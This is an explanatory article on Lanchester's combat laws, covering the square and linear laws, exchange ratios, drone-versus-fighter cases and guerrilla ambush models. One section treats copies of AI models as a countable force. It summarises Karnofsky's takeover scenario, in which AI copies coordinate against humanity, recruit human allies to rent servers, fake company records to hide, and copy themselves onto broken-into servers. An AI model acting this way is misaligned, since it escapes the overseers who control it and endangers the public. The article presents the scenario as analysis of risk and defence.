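# Lanchester's Laws and When Superior Numbers Compound in Conflict

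## When superior numbers count for more than their share

Lanchester's laws are two mathematical rules that relate the strength of a fighting force to the number of units in it. Military analysts have used them to compare armies, fleets and air forces, and biologists have tried applying them to fights among ants and chimpanzees. If one side has twice as many units as the other, and the units are equally good, it is twice as strong under the linear law and four times as strong under the square law. Which law applies depends on how the two sides reach and remove each other. In some fights neither law applies, and extra numbers may add very little.

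Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer and member of the Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, put the question in mathematical form in a series of articles for the journal *Engineering* in the autumn of 1914, which he reprinted in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). He imagined "Blue" and "Red" forces of 1,000 men each, with Blue catching half of Red alone. If the men fight with swords, each usually faces one opponent, and the surplus Blues stand behind the line with nobody to fight. About 500 Blues fall in killing 500 Reds, and the second battle starts at 500 against 500. With rifles, all 1,000 Blues can fire at the 500 Reds, and they kill them all while losing only 134 men. The remaining 866 then beat the other half of Red, bringing Blue's total losses to 293.

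Lanchester expected readers to object that morale, leadership and luck make such calculations ridiculous. He replied that military authorities and newspapers constantly counted the forces on each side, and that anyone who does so has already accepted a mathematical treatment, though only in its simplest form.

Others had the same idea. Osipov (1915) derived the same equations in *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties*, which a Russian military journal published between June and October. Robert Helmbold and Allan Rehm, who translated the articles into English, believe that Osipov knew nothing of Lanchester's work. They could not find out who Osipov was, or even his full first name. They also point to earlier work by two American naval officers. Jehu Chase applied calculus to the problem in a 1902 staff paper that stayed classified until 1972, and in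 1905 Bradley Fiske published a version with separate rounds of fire.

### Rates of loss and the price of a removal

Osipov began with plain arithmetic. Suppose Blue has 1,000 riflemen and Red has 800, and each rifleman puts 0.04 of an opponent out of action per unit of time, or one opponent every 25 units. In the first unit of time, Blue loses 0.04 × 800 = 32 men and Red loses 0.04 × 1,000 = 40, leaving 968 against 760. In the second unit, Blue loses 30 men and Red loses 39. In the third, the losses are 29 and 38. Each side's losses depend on how many opponents are still shooting, so one has to recalculate them after every step.

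Some notation makes this general. Let B and R be the current numbers of Blue and Red, and B₀ and R₀ the numbers at the start. The kill rate β is how many Reds one Blue unit removes per unit of time when it has a target, and ρ is how many Blues one Red unit removes. In Osipov's example both are 0.04. The rule he applied at each step is then

dB/dt = −ρR

dR/dt = −βB

The expression dB/dt is the rate at which B is changing at a given instant, and the minus sign means that B is shrinking. Blue's rate of loss equals the number of Reds still fighting multiplied by the rate at which each Red puts Blues out of action. Red's losses depend on the number of Blues in the same way. These are differential equations, which give the rate of change at each moment. Finding how many units are left after an hour requires adding up all the small changes along the way. Osipov's step-by-step table does this approximately,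 leaving 856 Blues and 612 Reds after five units of time. Shorter steps are more accurate because the losses respond sooner to the falling numbers. In the limit of infinitely short steps, 859 Blues and 615 Reds survive.

This pair of equations describes riflemen who can all see and shoot at the enemy. Other kinds of fight need different right-hand sides. Men who fire blindly into a wood, for instance, hit more targets when the wood holds more of them.

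The exchange ratio is the number of units the larger side loses for each opposing unit it removes, so a low ratio is good for the larger side. In the first step of Osipov's example, Blue loses 32 men and removes 40, an exchange ratio of 0.80. By the third step, it loses 29 and removes 38, a ratio of 0.76. The ratio can also cover a whole battle. Lanchester's Blues, with their rifles, lost 134 men and removed 500, a ratio of 0.27.

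Numbers compound when greater superiority lowers the larger side's exchange ratio, so that it loses fewer of its own for each enemy it removes. One can test for this by enlarging the larger force and checking whether the ratio falls. If Blue doubles to 2,000 in Lanchester's rifle example, still against 500 Reds, it loses about 64 men in all, and its exchange ratio drops from 0.27 to 0.13. Blue's total losses fall even though there are more Blues to be shot. Numbers do not compound for swordsmen in single combat, because the ratio stays at one Blue for one Red however many Blues wait in the rear, though numbers still decide which side has men left.

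As a battle goes on, the larger side usually makes up a growing share of the survivors. This happens under the linear law too, so a growing share does not by itself show that the advantage is compounding. The table compares two battles between 1,000 Blues and 500 Reds of equal quality, one fought in single combat and the other with every rifle in use.

| Reds left | Blues left, single combat | Blue share of survivors | Blues lost per further Red | Blues left, all rifles in use | Blue share of survivors | Blues lost per further Red |
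|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 67% | 1.00 | 1,000 | 67% | 0.50 |
| 250 | 750 | 75% | 1.00 | 901 | 78% | 0.28 |
| 100 | 600 | 86% | 1.00 | 872 | 90% | 0.11 |

The two fights are hard to tell apart from the shares alone. In single combat the share rises only because equal losses remove a larger fraction of a small force than of a large one. The price column shows the difference, staying at 1.00 for the swordsmen but falling by more than three quarters for the riflemen by the time 100 Reds remain.

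### Copies of an AI model as a countable force

The same question now comes up for AI systems, because a developer can train a model once and then run many copies of it. According to *Train once, deploy many*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), while each running instance, or copy, needs only a few dozen. Each copy needs its own share of computing power, so the chips a side can use limit how many copies it can field, much as money and population limit an army.

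*Counting AGIs*, an essay on how many human-level AI systems could run at once, argues that their impact depends mainly on how much each copy costs to run. If copies are expensive, little will change the day after they are invented. If they are cheap enough to run a hundred million, each as productive as a typical American worker, the effect would be like adding 100 million people to the 135 million who worked full-time in the US in 2024.

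Estimates of how many human workers today's AI systems are equivalent to have very wide ranges. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, starts from the roughly 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that OpenAI's GPT-5 model was producing each day. A person thinking at normal speed uses the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in a working day, which would make GPT-5 equivalent to some 80 million people. But the model often needs more tokens than a person to do the same job, and an estimate based on its token use in software tasks is only 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and counted only tasks that the model could already do.

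These workers far outnumber the model instances, however, because one instance handles many requests at once and writes much faster than a person thinks. OpenAI was then running its models on hardware equal to about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which could hold only about 13,000 instances at 36 chips each. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* combines number and speed in a similar way. It predicts that at the end of 2027, a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human.

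In Lanchester's terms, the number of copies goes into B and their speed into β. Under the linear law, fighting strength is βB, so a million copies at fifty times human speed are as strong as fifty million at human speed. Under the square law, strength is βB², so the fifty million slower copies are fifty times stronger than the million fast ones. A headline figure for "digital workers" is closer to βB than to B, so it is not enough on its own to calculate strength under the square law.

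### The argument from numbers and its mirror image

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that numbers alone could make AI dangerous. Earlier writers had mostly worried about a single system far cleverer than any human. Karnofsky assumed only that AI systems would roughly match humans at anything that can be done remotely from a computer, and that for whatever reason they would work together against humanity.

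Karnofsky based his count of AI copies on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing power future AI will need, partly by comparing it with the brain. He supposed that the first human-level system would arrive around 2036. Training it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the two gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or some 300 million years. Whoever had trained the system could therefore use the same amount of computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treated this number as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more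 hardware and research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

Karnofsky agreed that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off servers, but this did not reassure him much. The AIs might recruit human allies who would rent servers in their own names, or fake the records on a company's machines so that the AI copies seemed to be working for the company. He thought a world that deliberately ran very few human-level systems could be even more dangerous, because one system that broke into enough servers to copy itself would find plenty of spare computing power and few rivals for it.

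The same kind of count also supports a more hopeful argument. If computing power limits the number of copies, whoever holds most of the computing power can field most of the copies. At present that is not a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside anyone's control and against the interests of those who try to stop it. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), by the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak, measures intelligence, as a first approximation, in units of computing power, and divides its uses into attack, defence and neutral business. Barak argues that order holds today because the resources societies devote to defence and policing exceed those of criminals, terrorists and rogue states. More capable AI would amplify both sides, so he expects the balance to hold as long as defenders keep the larger share. He adds that the safe ratio could shift, because AI might not help attackers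 and defenders equally.

Ownership of AI chips is concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* attributes 71% of the tracked world total at the end of 2025 to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, up from 63% at the start of 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had about a quarter, and Chinese companies together had just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 were smuggled into China in 2024.

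Suppose a rogue AI got hold of computing power equal to 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world total was equal to about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the rogue AI would have about 0.5% of it. The five big owners would have about 140 times as much as the rogue AI.

The ownership figures are best read as a ceiling on the defender AI workforce, meaning the AI agents that legitimate organisations could run to protect their systems and remove a rogue AI, because owners also use their chips for other work. According to the central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the five developers that use the most chips (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI) together had around 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. They use these for research, training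 and serving customers. Much of the remainder does work such as choosing advertisements and social media posts, which Barak would class as neutral.

Karnofsky's later essay *Success without dignity* also describes a hopeful version, in which misaligned AI systems (those pursuing goals their makers did not intend) are rare compared with aligned ones. Humans and the aligned systems could then use their greater numbers to suppress the misaligned ones, and this advantage might reinforce itself. Karnofsky was optimistic about such a world but conceded that even heavily outnumbered misaligned systems might cause a catastrophe.

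The two arguments differ mainly over which side the copies are on. In his 2022 essay, Karnofsky supposed that AI systems across the world might coordinate, including most of those people were relying on for help. In that case the millions of copies in the big companies' data centres would count towards R, but the hopeful argument holds only if they stay in B.

Both also leave open how a lead in numbers becomes a lead in strength. Karnofsky writes only that "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". Defending copies that outnumber equally capable rogue copies ten to one are ten times as strong under the linear law and a hundred times as strong under the square law.

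## The square law

The square law follows from the two equations behind Osipov's table of riflemen:

dB/dt = −ρR

dR/dt = −βB

As before, B and R are the numbers still fighting, and β and ρ are their kill rates. B does not appear on the right-hand side of Blue's equation because a Red rifleman always has somebody to aim at, so he hits as many men per minute when facing 100 Blues as when facing 1,000. Blue's losses therefore slow only when Blue puts Reds out of action.

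### Why the numbers are squared

Dividing the upper equation by the lower one removes time from the problem:

dB/dR = ρR/(βB)

The left-hand side is now the number of Blues lost for each Red lost at a given moment. Rearranging gives βB dB = ρR dR, with everything about Blue on one side and everything about Red on the other. Integration then adds up the small changes from the start of the battle to any later moment. Adding up B dB gives half the change in B², and the same goes for R, so

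βB² − ρR² = βB₀² − ρR₀²

The right-hand side contains only starting numbers and kill rates, so the difference on the left stays the same throughout the battle. Osipov's riflemen all had the same kill rate, so it cancels out. At the start, 1,000² − 800² is 360,000. After five units of time, 859 Blues and 615 Reds remain, and 859² − 615² is still about 360,000.

Lanchester called this the "n-square law" and gave a geometrical proof for equal fighters. The proof represents Blue's force of B fighters by a square with sides of length B, and Red's force of R fighters by a square with sides of length R. When the sides of Blue's square shorten by a small amount, it loses an area of about 2B times that amount. Blue's losses in a short time are proportional to R, so its square shrinks in proportion to B × R. Red's losses are proportional to B, so its square loses the same area in the same time. When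 the smaller square has vanished, the area left in the larger one equals the initial difference between the two areas.

Blue wins if βB₀² is greater than ρR₀². Setting R to zero gives the number of Blues left at the end:

√(B₀² − (ρ/β)R₀²)

If 1,000 Blues fight 500 equally good Reds, √(1,000,000 − 250,000), or 866, Blues survive, which gives Lanchester's figure of 134 men lost. Beating another 500 Reds subtracts a further 250,000 under the root and leaves √500,000, or 707 men, for a total loss of 293. The second battle costs Blue 159 men, 25 more than the first, because Blue starts it with fewer men. If all 1,000 Reds had fought together, the two sides would have been equal.

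Against only 100 Reds, Blue has √(1,000,000 − 10,000) men left, or 995. It loses 5.

### How a lead grows over time

The equations also show how the battle unfolds. Suppose again that the kill rates are equal, and look at the gap between the two sides, B − R. In each short interval Blue loses βR and Red loses βB, so the gap widens at a rate of β(B − R). It grows in proportion to its own size, like money earning compound interest. The total number of fighters, B + R, shrinks in proportion to its own size. If t is the time since the start and e is the constant 2.718…, then

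B − R = (B₀ − R₀)e^(βt)

B + R = (B₀ + R₀)e^(−βt)

Half the sum of these two lines is B, and half their difference is R. In Osipov's example, the gap grows from 200 to 244 in five units of time, while the total falls from 1,800 to 1,474. When Red has nobody left, Blue still has 600 men, so its lead has tripled without reinforcements. In single combat, the lead would still be 200 at the end. When the kill rates differ, the same formulas hold with √β × B in place of B, √ρ × R in place of R, and √(βρ) in place of β in the exponents.

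If the two sides are exactly equal, the gap stays at zero, and both forces dwindle without either winning. Lanchester pointed out that this balance is unstable, since any advantage one side gains tends to grow.

He also noted that a law based on averages does not hold strictly for small numbers. According to the equations, two riflemen always beat one equally good rifleman and have 1.7 men left. If hits come at random, the lone rifleman wins one fight in six. He has a one-in-three chance of scoring the first hit, which leaves one man against one, and then an even chance of winning the duel. Between forces of 1,000 and 500, luck almost never changes the winner.

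### How the exchange ratio falls

The expression ρR/(βB), obtained by dividing the two equations, is the exchange ratio at a given moment. In a battle that Blue is winning, the ratio keeps falling because R shrinks by a larger fraction than B. When 1,000 Blues fight 500 equally good Reds, Blue loses 46 men in removing the first hundred Reds, then 37, 28, 17 and 6 in removing each hundred after that. Blue's advantage compounds because each Red removed reduces the fire on Blue, so more Blues survive to fight the remaining Reds.

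A larger initial lead also lowers the ratio for the whole battle. The table shows the outcomes when 1,000 Blues meet Red forces of different sizes and every rifleman has Osipov's kill rate of 0.04.

| Reds at start | Blues lost | Exchange ratio at start | Exchange ratio for whole battle | Units of time until no Reds remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 564 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 36.8 |
| 800 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 27.5 |
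| 500 | 134 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 13.7 |
| 250 | 32 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.5 |

Increasing Red's force ninefold, from 100 to 900, increases Blue's losses more than a hundredfold, because the larger force fires more heavily and keeps firing for nearly fifteen times as long.

When Blue is far stronger, its losses are roughly ρR₀²/(2βB₀). Doubling the Blue force then halves Blue's losses, and halving the Red force cuts them to a quarter. Lanchester concluded from the limiting case that a small force caught in the open by an overwhelmingly larger one can do almost no damage before it is destroyed. He excluded hidden or dug-in forces from this conclusion, because the larger side cannot use all its weapons against them.

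### How much quality is worth

Fighting strength rises with the square of numbers but only in proportion to the kill rate, so a large advantage in quality is needed to make up for a lack of numbers. A force with one third of its opponent's numbers needs nine times the kill rate to match it.

Lanchester considers two sides evenly matched if their losses leave the ratio between them unchanged. In his example, 500 Blues with magazine rifles fight 1,000 Reds with single-shot rifles. If Blue loses 100 men while Red loses 200, there are still two Reds for every Blue. Blue has done twice as much damage as Red with half as many men, so each Blue must have four times the kill rate of each Red. By the same reasoning, a force with a third of the enemy's numbers must do three times the damage to be evenly matched, so each of its men needs nine times the kill rate.

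The kill rates reflect protection as well as weapons, because ρ counts only the Blues that a Red removes. Armour that halves ρ helps Blue as much as weapons that double β. Lanchester did not think an equation could capture training or morale, any more than weighing a wine could reveal its quality, but he considered weapons well suited to this kind of calculation.

Lanchester asked how many machine-gunners could replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen if one gunner did as much damage in a given time as sixteen riflemen. Under the square law the answer is 250, because 16 × 250² equals 1,000². Dividing 1,000 by 16 gives only about 63, but that ignores the effect of enemy fire. The same fire is now aimed at 250 men instead of 1,000, so each gunner draws four times as much as a rifleman did and lasts a quarter as long on average. He does sixteen times a rifleman's damage for a quarter of the time,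 so he replaces four riflemen.

Suppose 63 gunners went into battle against 1,000 riflemen. The gunners would begin with slightly more combined firepower than the riflemen, but each gunner would face fire from about sixteen men. By the time the last gunner fell, they would have put only about 32 riflemen out of action.

Lanchester thought the calculation suited the Boer War, in which men mostly fired at individual opponents. He wrote that if the enemy is only sweeping an area with fire, a gunner is worth nearly the full sixteen riflemen.

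### Cheap aircraft against good ones

Military analysts still use the square law to compare a few excellent weapons with many cheap ones. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, includes quantity versus quality among its four competitions. As ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* recounts, the analysts start from the Me 262, a German jet fighter of the Second World War that was about nine times as lethal as the American propeller-driven P-51D Mustang. Under the square law, three Mustangs for every Me 262 would have cancelled that advantage. The analysts suggest that nine to one is probably about the largest lead in quality that any side can hope for against a sophisticated peer.

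They then apply the same reasoning to autonomous aircraft. In ScienceBlog's example, 300 advanced fighters, each nine times as lethal as its opponents, meet 950 cheap drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' strength is 950², or 902,500. The drones win, but the survivors' formula leaves only about 304 of them, so they lose 646 to destroy 300 fighters. At first they lose nearly three drones for every fighter, and that ratio falls below one only when about 36 fighters are left. Numbers compound here as they did for the riflemen, but the larger side takes heavy losses before it benefits. With twice as many drones, it would lose about 227 instead of 646.

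A Chinese J-20, a modern fighter with a pilot, would cost an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At those prices, the 950 drones would cost about as much as 202 J-20s, or two thirds as much as the 300 fighters they defeat. If both sides spent the same amount, each J-20 would have to be 4.7², or about 22, times as lethal as a drone to make the fight even. Without AI, the side with more aircraft had to outspend its opponent to overcome the opponent's lead in quality. Autonomous aircraft need no cockpit, life support or pilot training, and an air force could store them for years like missiles.

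ScienceBlog writes that the drones win "every time", which is too strong. Their margin is small, and the 300 fighters would win if their advantage in lethality were slightly above ten to one. The result also depends on the square law. Under the linear law, the fighters' strength would be 9 × 300, or 2,700, against 950 for the drones, and the fighters would win easily. The 950 drones therefore win only if nearly all of them can join the fight and find targets.

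Burdette et al. call their work a preliminary assessment and recommend that the US military look for ways to use AI to exploit mass. ScienceBlog reports that this would require changes in habits as well as equipment. Commanders would have to accept losing many aircraft, and buyers would have to resist adding features that made cheap drones expensive.

*Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article from the US Army War College, also uses Lanchester's laws to explain the value of mass. It pairs them with Hughes's salvo equations, which describe fleets that fire missiles in separate bursts rather than in the steady stream the square law assumes.

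### What the two equations assume

- Both sides have all their units in the fight from the start.
- Every unit can reach an opponent for as long as it survives.
- Every unit aims at a live opponent and switches to another at once when that one is gone.
- Finding a target takes no longer when few opponents are left.
- Extra units never get in each other's way.
- All units on the same side are equally good and equally hard to remove.
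- Kill rates stay constant, with no fatigue, learning or shortage of ammunition.
- Fire is continuous.
- Neither side gets reinforcements, and removed units do not come back.
- Neither side retreats, hides or surrenders.
- A side's whole fighting strength lies in the units that the equations count.
- Numbers are large enough for luck to average out.

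## The linear law and its two origins

The square law requires that every unit can reach an opponent and that targets stay as easy to find when few are left. If either condition fails on both sides, the linear law can apply instead. It can come from duels, where surplus fighters have nobody to fight, or from area fire, where gunners shoot blindly into a region they think the enemy occupies. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) lists these cases as a First Linear Law for ancient combat with blades and a Second Linear Law for modern indirect fire.

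### Duels

Lanchester wrote that in older warfare a soldier parried blows with his own sword or shield, so one opponent was enough to keep him busy. Lanchester's example of a sword fight between 1,000 Blues and 500 Reds was of this kind.

The number of duels in progress equals the size of the smaller force, written min(B, R). If ρ and β are the rates at which Reds and Blues win their duels, then

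dB/dt = −ρ min(B, R)

dR/dt = −β min(B, R)

With 1,000 Blues, 500 Reds and Osipov's kill rate of 0.04 on both sides, there are 500 duels, and each side loses 20 men in the first unit of time. Dividing the upper equation by the lower one cancels min(B, R) and leaves

dB/dR = ρ/β

This is the exchange ratio, and neither B nor R appears in it. Rearranging and integrating as before gives

βB − ρR = βB₀ − ρR₀

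Blue wins if βB₀ is greater than ρR₀, and has B₀ − (ρ/β)R₀ men left. For the sword fight, this gives 1,000 − 500, or 500 survivors. Quality is worth more than under the square law, because a force with a third of its opponent's numbers needs three times the kill rate to match it instead of nine.

Lanchester knew he was describing an extreme. Towards the end of a battle, the last few men would each face more than one opponent. An army that broke and ran exposed itself to everyone chasing it, and even ancient archers could concentrate their arrows on a few men.

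### Area fire

Lanchester then considered long-range fire into an area that the enemy is known to hold. Suppose each shell covers 1% of the area and 500 Reds lie evenly across it. An average shell hits five of them. When only 250 are left, the same shell hits two or three. Losses therefore depend on the number of targets as well as the number of shooters:

dB/dt = −ρRB

dR/dt = −βBR

Here β and ρ are rates per target. One Blue removes βR Reds per unit of time, so β is much smaller than a kill rate for aimed fire and has different units. Fain pointed out in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (1977) that anyone comparing killing rates under the two laws has to allow for this difference.

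If one Blue removes 0.04 Reds per unit of time while 500 Reds are in the area, then β is 0.04/500, or 0.00008. If ρ is the same and 1,000 Blues face 500 Reds, each side loses about 0.00008 × 1,000 × 500 = 40 men in the first unit of time. The losses are equal because Blue's larger force has twice as many shooters but also gives Red twice as many targets.

Dividing the equations cancels the product BR and again leaves dB/dR = ρ/β. The constant βB − ρR follows as it did for duels, and Blue again loses 500 men to eliminate 500 Reds. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives the general rule that the linear law holds whenever the ratio of the two sides' loss rates does not depend on how many units either side has.

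This result requires each side's area to stay the same size however many men are in it. If Blue packs another 1,000 men into the same ground, every Red shell hits twice as many. If the new men instead occupy an equal stretch of new ground, and Red has to spread its fire over both, ρ halves and the 2,000 Blues lose 250 men instead of 500. Similarly, if survivors keep closing up and the enemy narrows its fire to match, each shell hits as many men as before, and the fight follows the square law even though nobody is aiming at an individual.

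### What extra numbers still achieve

The table compares fights in which 1,000 or 2,000 Blues face 500 Reds, using the rates above and keeping the areas fixed. Each calculation stops when five Reds remain because, under the linear law's equations, Red's strength approaches zero but never reaches it.

| Kind of fight | Blues lost, starting with 1,000 | Units of time | Blues lost, starting with 2,000 | Units of time |
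|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duels | 495 | 115 | 495 | 115 |
| Area fire on both sides | 495 | 98 | 495 | 36 |
| Aimed fire on both sides | 134 | 14 | 64 | 6 |

In duels, the second thousand Blues only make the reserve larger. Under area fire, they shorten the fight by almost two thirds, which could matter a great deal if Red is shelling a town or expecting reinforcements. Superior numbers still win under the linear law, but they do not reduce the winner's losses. Measured by the exchange ratio, numbers compound only in the bottom row.

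### Choosing which law to fight under

Lanchester used the difference between the laws to show that a force may have to charge superior weapons. A Blue force of 100 machine-gunners faces 1,200 Red riflemen, with each machine gun again worth sixteen rifles. At long range, each side can only sweep the other's front with fire, so the linear law applies. Blue's strength is 16 × 100, or 1,600, against Red's 1,200. Red loses sixteen men for every gunner it kills, so 25 gunners are still alive when the riflemen are gone.

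Now suppose the riflemen advance until every man on both sides is an individual target, losing half their number on the way. At close range the square law applies, so the 600 survivors have a strength of 600² = 360,000, and the gunners have 16 × 100² = 160,000. The riflemen win with about 447 men left. They could have lost 800 men during the advance and still met the gunners on equal terms.

In the calculation, all 100 gunners are still alive when the riflemen arrive. If the riflemen fired as they advanced, they would hit about 38 gunners while losing 600 men, at a ratio of sixteen to one. But as Osipov observed, advancing attackers do not shoot and are exposed from head to foot. Lanchester also assumed that a machine gun is worth sixteen rifles at any range. A different figure at close range would change the margin, but a gun would have to be worth 36 rifles there for the gunners to hold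 off 600 men.

A side with many ordinary fighters should therefore try to get close enough for aimed fire, while a side with fewer but better-armed fighters should keep its distance. Ian Bellany's *Fighting Asymmetric Wars* (2002) applied this argument to the war in Afghanistan. Bellany supposed that a machine gun was worth 25 rifles. To match 1,000 riflemen, an army would then need 200 machine-gunners if both sides could aim, but only 40 if both were firing at positions. The side with more men would want daylight, short range and little cover. The better-armed side, if it wanted to avoid casualties, would do better to pull back and rely on artillery and aircraft.

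Bellany thought the British had failed to see this in the Boer War, when their opponents gathered quickly and closed in whenever they had the chance. American and British commanders in Afghanistan seemed to have learned the lesson, but fighting from a distance used a great deal of ammunition, because few shots hit anything of military value, and it rarely produced a clear defeat. It also gave commanders less control over whom they hit, so they needed better intelligence and risked killing more civilians and more of their own troops. Bellany noted that publics unwilling to accept casualties among their soldiers were also becoming less willing to accept civilian deaths.

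A commander also can't always choose the range. An ambush can force the better-armed side into a close fight, which is why Bellany valued the mobility to get out of one. A side would do better still if it could aim while its enemy had to fire blindly, but that combination follows neither law.

Even at close range, the larger side may not get a square-law fight. MacKay considers a huge force facing a few opponents with far better weapons. The few have targets all around them, while most of the larger force cannot use its weapons. At first, the damage the larger force does depends on how many opponents there are to attack, and its extra members add nothing. If the better-armed side would win easily under the linear law, it wins at least the early stages of this fight, even where the square law predicts its defeat.

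### Exponents between one and two

Lanchester expected most land battles to mix aimed fire with area fire. One way to represent this mixture is to write fighting strength as βB^α, with an exponent α between 1 and 2. Osipov tried 3/2, which fitted his list of historical battles better than 2 did. With this exponent, doubling a force makes it about 2.8 times as strong.

The exchange ratio at any moment is then (ρ/β)(R/B)^(α−1). If Blue outnumbers equally good Reds by four to one, it loses one man for each Red lost under the linear law, half a man with an exponent of 1.5, and a quarter of a man under the square law. With an exponent of 1.5, 1,000 Blues fighting 500 Reds lose 252 men over the whole battle, while 2,000 Blues lose 170. Superior numbers therefore still compound at this exponent, but less strongly than for riflemen with clear targets.

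A fitted exponent describes how losses vary with numbers without explaining why. MacKay sets out a general model, proposed by Jerome Bracken, that makes the difficulty plain:

dB/dt = −ρR^p B^q

dR/dt = −βB^p R^q

The power p measures how strongly losses rise with the number of attackers, and q measures how strongly they rise with the number of targets. Dividing the equations and adding up the changes, as before, gives α = 1 + p − q. The exponent α is therefore 2 for aimed fire (p = 1, q = 0) and 1 for area fire (p = 1, q = 1). Only the difference between p and q affects α, so very different fights can have the same exponent.

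An exponent of 1.5 could come from a fight in which every attacker can shoot but targets become harder to find as they thin out (p = 1, q = 0.5). It could equally come from a fight in which every target is in plain view but attackers get in each other's way (p = 0.5, q = 0). A commander needs better scouts in the first case and a wider front in the second, but can't tell from the exponent alone which case applies.

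A mixture of the two laws can also look like a single law with an intermediate exponent. Fain reports an argument by the analyst D. Willard that a large battle consists of many small fights, some following one law and some the other. Suppose 1,000 Blues and 500 Reds split equally into two battles, one of duels and one of aimed fire. Blue loses 250 men in the duels and 67 under aimed fire, for a total of 317. An exponent of about 1.33 would give the same total, although neither half followed such a law. If Blue instead starts with 2,000 men against the same 500 Reds, again split equally, it loses 282, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.26. The best-fitting exponent changed with the odds, even though both halves were fought as before.

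*Fractal Effects in Lanchester Models of Combat* (2009) derives general formulas for losses from a fractal model of how forces are distributed in space, so uneven spacing may also be enough to change the exponent. Osipov suspected that the larger side suffered more than the square law predicted because it was usually attacking opponents under cover. He also thought that on very long fronts, the extra men often had nobody opposite them.

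Total casualties cannot distinguish these explanations, but the rate of loss sometimes can. If Blue doubles its force against the same number of Reds, Red's initial rate of loss doubles when the only problem is finding targets, but rises by only 41% when the problem is crowding. The same test distinguishes the two origins of the linear law, because doubling the larger force doubles the smaller side's initial rate of loss under area fire and leaves it unchanged in duels.

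## Aimed fire and opponents who hide

Riflemen who aim every shot can still end up fighting under the linear law if targets take longer to find as they thin out. Suppose one of Osipov's riflemen needs 25 units of time to hit an opponent he can see. When there are 500 Reds, he finds the next one in one unit, so each kill takes 26 units. When only five Reds remain on the same ground, finding one takes a hundred times as long, so each kill takes 125 units. His aim hasn't changed, but his kill rate has dropped from 0.038 to 0.008 per unit of time because he now spends four fifths of his time searching.

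Karr (1983) showed that each law can arise in two ways. When attackers remove targets one at a time, the square law applies if targets are so numerous or easy to identify that each attacker finds them at a constant rate, and the linear law applies if that rate is proportional to the number of targets left. When attackers fire into an area, the square law applies if the survivors close up, and the linear law applies if they stay spread out. In both cases, the square law holds only if an attacker's next search or shot is as likely to succeed late in the battle as at the start.

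Hiding breaks this condition, and Lanchester made an exception for "a small force concealed or 'dug in'". He expected his law to fit sea battles better than land battles, because ships have no trenches and naval gunners always aim at a particular ship. He thought aircraft would resemble ships in this respect, but that cavalry caught in the open by aeroplanes would have to scatter as widely as possible or take to the woods.

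*Dispersed combat as mass action with finite search* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2016) models soldiers who each see only part of the battlefield and shoot only if an opponent is there. If x opponents are scattered at random over the battlefield, a soldier who sees a share s of it has a (1 − s)ˣ chance of seeing none of them. The rate of loss is within 10% of the square law's if each soldier has an average of 2.3 opponents in view, and within 1% if he has 4.6.

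A soldier who sees 4.6% of the ground has a 99% chance of having a target when he faces 100 opponents, a 38% chance when ten are left, and a 4.6% chance when one is left. A single battle can therefore begin under the square law and end under the linear law. Pincombe and colleagues found that limited sight made little difference to large forces on a battlefield of fixed size, but it mattered for forces of any size if the battlefield grew with them, so that opponents stayed sparse. Their model leaves out cooperation, so a soldier with nothing in view gets no help from a comrade who can see several targets.

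### When only one side can hide

In Lanchester's two laws, either both sides can aim or neither can. *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (Deitchman, 1962) combines the two cases to describe an ambush. The guerrillas can see the soldiers and aim at them, while the soldiers can only fire into the area where they think the guerrillas are.

Let Red be the hidden side, and let the hiding space P be the number of places where a Red might be. A Blue who fires into one of these places at random hits R/P Reds for every one he would hit with a clear target. The equations are

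dB/dt = −ρR

dR/dt = −βBR/P

P depends on the weapon as well as the terrain. If one shell destroys everything in 1% of a wood, the wood offers 100 places to hide from shells. A rifle bullet covers far less ground, so the same wood offers many more places to hide from bullets.

Dividing the upper equation by the lower one gives the exchange ratio:

dB/dR = ρP/(βB)

R has cancelled out. As Reds fall, fewer of them shoot at Blue, but those who remain become harder to hit in the same proportion. Rearranging gives βB dB = ρP dR, and adding up the changes from the start of the fight gives

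βB² − 2ρPR = βB₀² − 2ρPR₀

The two sides are evenly matched when both would run out together, which happens if

βB₀² = 2ρR₀P

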